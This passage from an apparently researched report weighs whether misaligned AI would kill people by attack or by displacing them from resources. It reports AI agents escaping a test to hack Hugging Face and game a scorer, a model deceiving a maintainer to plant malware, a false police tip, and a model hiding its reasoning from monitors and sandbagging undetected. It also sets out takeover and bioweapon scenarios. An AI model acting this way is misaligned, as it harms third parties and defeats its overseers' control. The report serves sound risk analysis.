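The game probably encouraged some of this. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the models were competing for territory in games that always had a winner. The instructions also gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader, so a model playing that part well would take risks.

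Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint when they asked models for one-off recommendations. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and had eight models choose among taking no military action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

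The studies' results differ partly because they counted nuclear use differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and he counted a game if the model used a nuclear weapon on any turn. A model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. Payne's rates were still far higher, at 64% to 86%, and the pressure of facing an opponent that was also escalating may explain much of the remaining difference.

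Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. The models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% they mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A government can't rely on an adviser that, given the same facts, sometimes recommends a nuclear threat and sometimes recommends talks. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers threatened or used nuclear force when the models advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

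In both experiments, the models did the job they had been given, so the results are evidence about what might happen if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions. They provide little evidence about whether an AI would start a war for reasons of its own. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. If a government broke that promise and an AI started an all-out war, the death toll could be enormous, but some people would probably survive, as the RAND researchers concluded.

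### The developers' own ratings

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could help cause. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability, meaning skill at breaking into computer systems. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a higher rating, Critical, which it had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, a model rated Critical can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

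OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra two days later, gives no rating for biology. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. One of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was available to participants in the biology trial. The trial's modest results are mildly reassuring about that generation of models.

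These are companies' judgements of their own products. A high rating is both embarrassing and good advertising, so it is hard to say whether companies have more incentive to overstate or understate their ratings.

Cyber capability matters to the attack route mainly because hacking is one way to get control of physical systems, which RAND lists among the things an attacker would need. An AI that is good at hacking could also steal money or copy itself to other computers, but none of these would give it robots to replace the people who maintain its hardware.

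### What agents sought in the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit known software flaws. For the test, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that the agents were looking for hidden answers to the test.

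METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated and came to a slightly different conclusion. They found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the automatic scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Much of the discussion on the agents' message board was about tricking the scorer into accepting solutions to challenges that looked impossible. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get better marks.

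The damage Hugging Face disclosed was limited. It said the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but it found no evidence of changes to its public models.

Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Hobbhahn's meaning matches this report's definition of misalignment. But Woodward's point also matters, because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, which made attacking a real company a smaller step for them than for an agent booking flights.

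Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes other cases. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up in the spam folder. The same summer, Britain's AI Security Institute asked another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model tried to plant malicious software in a real project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge of the project into approving the change.

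On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that some of the alleged intrusions exposed employees' personal data and that most had not been public before. OpenAI denied that it had systematically neglected safety and said that all large AI developers face such risks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

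In the cases where the agents' task is known, the agents were trying to finish a task or raise a score. None was looking for a weapon to hurt people or trying to get land, electricity or money, so these cases are poor examples of either route to extinction.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack resemble Omohundro's chess robot, which would rob a bank to buy chess books. A better test score is about as harmless as a goal can be, yet the agents broke into a company to get one. The attack is evidence that AI systems will take things they have no right to when doing so helps with a goal. It is much weaker evidence that they will keep accumulating resources, because the agents were after particular information and already had free use of the computers they ran on.

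Mythos 5 is the most worrying case for the attack route, because the model deceived a person who stood in the way of its goal. Deceiving someone is still far less serious than killing them. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to behave like this.

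### Electricity, water and land

The growth of data centres is the closest thing to evidence about the displacement route. The electricity figures below are International Energy Agency estimates. The bottom row shows how much land solar panels would need to supply that electricity, at the 40 watts per square metre assumed earlier.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 945–950 TWh |
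| Share of the world's electricity | about 1.5% | about 1.7% | just under 3% |
| Equivalent area of solar panels | 1,200 km² | 1,400 km² | 2,700 km² |

AI accounts for only part of this, since data centres also handle email, video and banking. Even the 2030 figure would take an area about the size of Luxembourg, or less than 0.02% of the world's cropland. Data centres also use water, mostly for cooling and for generating their electricity. The agency has estimated this at about 560 billion litres a year, roughly 0.01% of the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells.

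The effects can be much larger where data centres cluster. PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 American states, holds auctions to ensure there will be enough power stations. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the auction for 2025–26 to data centres. Analysts expected this to add about $18 a month to an average household's bill in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. One large site can also leave a dry town short of water.

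When data centres raise electricity prices, a family that struggles to pay its bill experiences a mild form of the process that Kulveit and his colleagues fear, in which machines outbid people for energy. But the bidders are still companies run by people, and they build data centres because customers pay for what the computers do. An aluminium smelter raises its neighbours' bills in the same way. People are not yet competing for electricity with a misaligned AI that has goals of its own.

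People can also stop data centres from expanding. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for them, which is the kind of checkpoint Richards and colleagues had in mind.

How long people have depends on how fast data centres' electricity use grows. Going from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030 means doubling about every five years. At that pace, data centres would need about 70 years to use as much power as solar panels on all the world's cropland could supply. This is not a forecast, because bills would become unaffordable long before then and growth might speed up or stop. But it does show that present demand is far from threatening the food supply, and that the danger depends heavily on industry growing far faster than data centres do now.

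A misaligned AI might compete for computers before it competes for land. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, describes a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves onto rented or hacked servers and earn or steal enough to keep running. The copies that were best at getting resources would spread. The post suggests this could begin by the end of 2027, but that date is based partly on an answer from an AI forecasting tool. The post also says such copying is impractical for now, because running a leading model takes about a million dollars' worth of chips.

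If AI systems did seize resources, people would lose servers before they lost farmland. Data centres use less than 0.3% of the energy humanity consumes, so AI systems that seized all of them would still leave almost all of the energy supply untouched. Deaths would come from the failure of services that depend on the servers, such as hospital records, payments and food deliveries. People could also respond by cutting the power, which would be crude but effective.

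### Judging future systems by present ones

A model's behaviour can change sharply with its circumstances. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seemed almost passive and used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not be sure that time pressure alone caused the change. Still, anyone who had seen only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged the model. A superintelligence that no longer needed people would be in a far less familiar situation than a model playing a game with a deadline.

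More capable models may also be harder to test. OpenAI reported that Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This is evidence of ability, not intent, but the same ability would let a misaligned model pass its safety tests, so Astra's good results are somewhat less reassuring.

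Tests of present systems also tell us more about attack than about displacement. A company can find out in a few days whether a model will hack a server, and researchers can learn in eight weeks whether it helps beginners grow cells. To see whether an AI would leave farmland alone, somebody would have to give it control of an industry large enough to need the land. The record therefore contains several attacks on computer systems and no case of an AI displacing people, but this would be so even if displacement were the greater danger in the long run.

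## How forecasters divide the expected deaths between the routes

Comparing the routes relies partly on guesswork because nobody can run an AI takeover as an experiment. Ryan Greenblatt's guess is the most useful for this comparison because he gave separate figures for different causes of death. In his notes for Redwood Research, he estimated that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

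He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. All his figures assume that a takeover happens, so someone who thinks a takeover is 20% likely would divide them by five, which gives a 5% chance of extinction.

### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt guessed that an AI was about 85% likely to have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He put the chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was racing a rival, at about 20%, then lowered it to 15% because some AIs might care about people a lot. The motive would therefore protect people in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of cases, leaving 28% in which it would not. Some AIs might not want to expand their industry quickly, so he settled on a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

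The 15% chance of extinction adds 15 percentage points to expected deaths. The 10% chance that most people die but some survive adds about 7 more. Expansion might also kill a smaller share of people in the remaining cases, which adds roughly another 7. The total is 29%, which he rounded to 30%.

Next he considered deaths in the takeover itself. An AI might kill people to win or hold on to power, and failed attempts might kill many more. He guessed that if expansion did not cause extinction, the takeover would kill 25% of people on average and have a 5% chance of killing everyone. Expansion doesn't cause extinction in 85% of cases, so the takeover adds 0.85 × 25 = 21% of people to expected deaths and 0.85 × 5 = 4% to the chance of extinction.

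Finally, an AI might want people dead as an end in itself, or want to alter them so drastically that Greenblatt counts it as death. Humans appear often in training data, so an AI could pick up strange preferences about them. He thought this unlikely, giving it an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

| Cause of death | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
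| Industrial expansion | 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 21% | 4% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | not given | 4% |
| Greenblatt's total | about 50% | about 25% |

The extinction figures add up to 23%, close to Greenblatt's rounded total of 25%. Expected deaths can't simply be added, because a person killed by one route can't also be killed by another. Greenblatt took the 25% chance that everyone dies and added 35% of people in the other 75% of cases, which comes to 51%. The 35% fits his other guesses, which imply that in cases without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover 21% and the wish to kill perhaps 3%. The chance of escaping all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 64%, so about 36% die.

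Displacement therefore accounts for more than three times as much extinction risk as the takeover. If an AI that wants people dead also counts as an attacker, the ratio falls to less than two to one (15% against 8%).

Which route causes more expected deaths depends on which is counted first. Greenblatt counted extinction through expansion first, although the takeover would happen first. If the takeover is instead counted first and kills 25% of people in every case, only 75% remain for expansion to kill. 30% of those would be 22.5% of the original population, slightly less than the takeover killed. Counting in this order barely changes the extinction figures, which become 5% for the takeover and 14% for expansion.

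### Which guesses decide the ranking

The table below changes one of Greenblatt's guesses at a time and keeps the others in proportion. It leaves out the wish to kill.

| Changed guess | Extinction through expansion | Extinction through the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4% |
| Motive to spare people: 35% likely instead of 85% | 38% | 3% |
| Motive to spare people: 15% likely | 47% | 3% |
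| Takeover kills everyone: 20% likely instead of 5% | 15% | 17% |

The 35% in the second row is Greenblatt's own estimate of the chance that an AI would care enough about people to spare them without any reward, which he gave in a later comment on the Redwood Research notes. Most of his optimism came from trade, in which aliens or others give the AI something in return for sparing people. This could include trade with parties the AI can never contact, which philosophers call acausal trade. Each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Greenblatt thought trade was about 75% likely to give the AI a reason to spare people, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

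It is uncomfortable for an estimate of human survival to depend on whether an AI would care about people even a little. One reader, who doubted that either kindness or trade would lead an AI to spare people, put the chance that it would care that much at no more than 10% to 15%, which roughly matches the third row of the table.

Another reader doubted that an AI that cared slightly about people would set aside a small share of its resources for them. The reader argued that even a billionth of everything the AI could reach might be a whole galaxy. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer that people survive, but prefer an extra galaxy of computers even more. Greenblatt answered that he meant a kind of caring that would lead an AI to give up a small share of its resources even when it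 could do a great deal with them. He thought that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy.

Greenblatt conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep people. He also became slightly more pessimistic. He had earlier put the chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity at 25%, but in the same later comment he put the chance that it would kill more than half at about 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

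A slight motive to spare people has much less effect on deaths in the takeover than on deaths in the expansion afterwards. Sparing people during expansion might take a billionth of an AI's resources, but sparing them during a war could lower its chance of winning by several percentage points. An AI that cares enough to build shelters for people after it wins could still release a plague beforehand. The risk from expansion is therefore higher in the second and third rows, while the risk from the takeover is almost unchanged.

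### How many people a takeover would kill

The two routes would be equally likely to cause extinction if the chance that the takeover kills everyone were about 18% instead of 5%. They would cause equal expected deaths if the takeover killed about 35% of people on average instead of 25%. Some of Greenblatt's readers thought both figures should be much higher.

One reader called killing people to secure a takeover by far the most plausible path to extinction. An AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would face the risk that people might launch missiles, sabotage it or build a competitor. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, it could remove all of these dangers at once with a virus. In this reader's view, an AI could safely leave people alive only if it became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly.

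Greenblatt pointed out that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population, and that plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Several readers disputed the comparison with an AI takeover, because people who seize a country usually want its inhabitants to work for or obey them, and may need foreigners to keep trading with them, while an AI with robots would need none of this. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live on mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens.

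His better argument was that an AI might gain more by gathering power quietly while people can still fight back, since mass killing would provoke a stronger response, and that killing people adds little once they can't. He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. That matters a great deal for extinction, and none of the coup comparisons cover it.

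Another reader expected AI to start a nuclear war and rebuild from whatever factories and robots survived. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the reader withdrew their own higher estimate. A takeover of this kind would add a lot to expected deaths but little to the chance of extinction.

Greenblatt expected weaker AIs to kill more people in a takeover, because they would find it harder to win safely. He also thought that if there were many rogue AIs, at least one would be more likely to benefit from a pandemic. Some of those AIs might attack and never win. An estimate that assumes a takeover leaves out cases where people defeat the AI for good, and almost all the deaths in those cases would come from attacks. Suppose a takeover is 20% likely, and there is also a 10% chance of a defeated attack that kills a fifth of humanity. Expansion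 then causes 0.2 × 30% = 6% expected deaths. Attacks during a takeover cause 0.2 × 21% = 4.2%, and the defeated attack adds 2%, for a total of 6.2%, slightly more than expansion.

### The estimate of 89%

One critic of Greenblatt's notes thought that AI would probably kill either very few people or everyone, and reached about 89% expected deaths given a takeover. The estimate starts from these chances, which do not assume a takeover:

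| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant of people in something like a zoo | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

The 89% appears to come from counting only the first two rows as takeovers. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle row, expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33%, and dividing by the 37% chance of takeover gives 89%. This assumes every takeover kills more than 1% of people. If 13 of the 63 percentage points in the bottom row were takeovers with few deaths, the result would be 33 / 50, or 66%. So part of the gap between 50% and 89% may come from disagreement about whether some takeovers kill few people.

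The critic gave several reasons for expecting extremes. Fatal airliner crashes commonly kill everyone on board and much less often kill about half. Deaths also tend to rise sharply once defences such as armies and hospitals fail. The airliner comparison is the weaker argument, because passengers are all in one place while humanity is spread across every continent. RAND's study found that this dispersal makes extinction hard to achieve with weapons.

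The critic argued that people would fight rather than let factories boil the oceans, and that either they would win or the AI would exterminate them. If that is right, many of the deaths that Greenblatt attributes to expansion would be deliberate killings. The critic did not divide the 89% between causes, but this argument suggests that weapons would usually be the cause of death and land or energy the motive.

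Paul Christiano's guess was closer to Greenblatt's. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, rather than higher, mostly because sparing them would take so few resources.

### Factories and weapons in the published scenarios

Two well-known stories about human extinction use both routes, but in opposite orders. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project with two endings, aims for predictive accuracy but presents itself as one of many possible futures. In the "race" ending, people have already handed most of their institutions over to AI. For about three months, a system named Consensus-1 builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that the remaining people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers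 them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

In *AI 2027*, the AI uses a weapon to kill people because it wants land. Critch and Tsimerman sort such events by intent, so they would count this as deliberate killing by an AI. Greenblatt remarked that the killing hardly improved the AI's chances of taking over, because it had already won.

This is a problem for using Greenblatt's figures to rank the routes. His "industrial expansion" includes cases in which an AI kills people because they are mildly in its way, so the ending of *AI 2027* seems to belong there. But killing people with biological weapons counts as an attack under the definition of the attack route, whatever the motive. If a third of the extinctions he attributes to expansion involved such weapons, displacement would cause extinction in 10% of takeovers and attack in 13% (5 + 4 + 4).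 The two routes would be equal if the share were a little under a quarter. Greenblatt didn't estimate this share, though it matters as much to the ranking as any number he gave.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubted that the biological attack would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argued that only one side in the scenario benefits from advanced technology. By 2030 in that world, people would have far better tools than now, and some of these would presumably help them defend themselves. His objection is reasonable for a society that controls its own defences, but it has less force in this ending because AI runs almost everything by the time of the attack.

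In Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI, Sable, uses a weapon first, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. Sable still needs people to maintain its computers, so it avoids a plague that would kill everyone. It creates a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives people 12 kinds of cancer about a month later. Only Sable's software can design cures fast enough, so people devote every advanced computer chip to running it, and Sable can influence who is saved. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity (830 million people today) has died, and robots take over the jobs of the dead.

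About three years after it first appears, Sable works out how to improve itself safely and becomes a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would then probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it didn't, they would die as its industry spread. The attack in this story makes people dispensable without wiping them out. The last deaths could come by either route, so the story doesn't favour either as the cause of extinction.

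In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, most likely while consuming the Earth for resources, but they don't give a percentage. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten and put their institute's estimate at around 95% to 99%, though he found the institute cagey about it. His own estimate was below 25%.

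A detailed story adds little support for a number like 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Resources for Part II* that their scenario isn't a prediction, and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plausible choices. Five steps that are each 80% likely have only a 33% chance of all happening. They argue that the outcome is still predictable because many paths lead to it, much as a beginner will lose to a strong chess program even though nobody can foresee the moves. The chess result is predictable because people have played the program many times. A reviewer for Lawfare considered the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven.

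### Forecasts of AI extinction as a whole

Most public estimates don't divide the deaths between weapons and competition for resources, so they are compatible with either route being more dangerous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, according to Axios.

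The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is an older but more systematic source. It took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and asked forecasters to argue with one another and revise their estimates. Some were AI experts. Others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. These were their median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Group | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI causes extinction |
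|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is about a fifth of their estimate for catastrophe, and the experts' is a quarter. One reason forecasters gave for such a gap was that killing nearly everyone is very hard. That is a stronger argument against extinction by weapons than against extinction by displacement, which doesn't require finding every survivor. Forecasters would need another reason to dismiss displacement, such as doubting that AI would control so much industry.

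The five-year limit also affects what counts as a catastrophe. A pandemic could easily kill 10% of humanity in that time, but if the same number starved over 30 years as they gradually lost their farmland, their deaths would not qualify. The catastrophe figures are therefore weighted towards sudden attacks, and the gap between the columns can't show how forecasters would have divided the deaths.

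The tournament's superforecasters gave 2035 as their median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This suggests that they underestimated how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't show that they misjudged how hard people are to kill.

An extinction forecast is much harder to test. If AI never takes over, nobody will learn whether Greenblatt's 50% or the critic's 89% was closer, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to check. Forecasters also read one another's arguments, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same number of independent measurements. One reader of Greenblatt's notes never knew how seriously to take such percentages and suspected that too little might be known to justify any number. Greenblatt thought that raising the estimate of expected deaths from 25%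 to 90%, or the chance of extinction from 10% to 90%, probably shouldn't change what people do about AI takeover.
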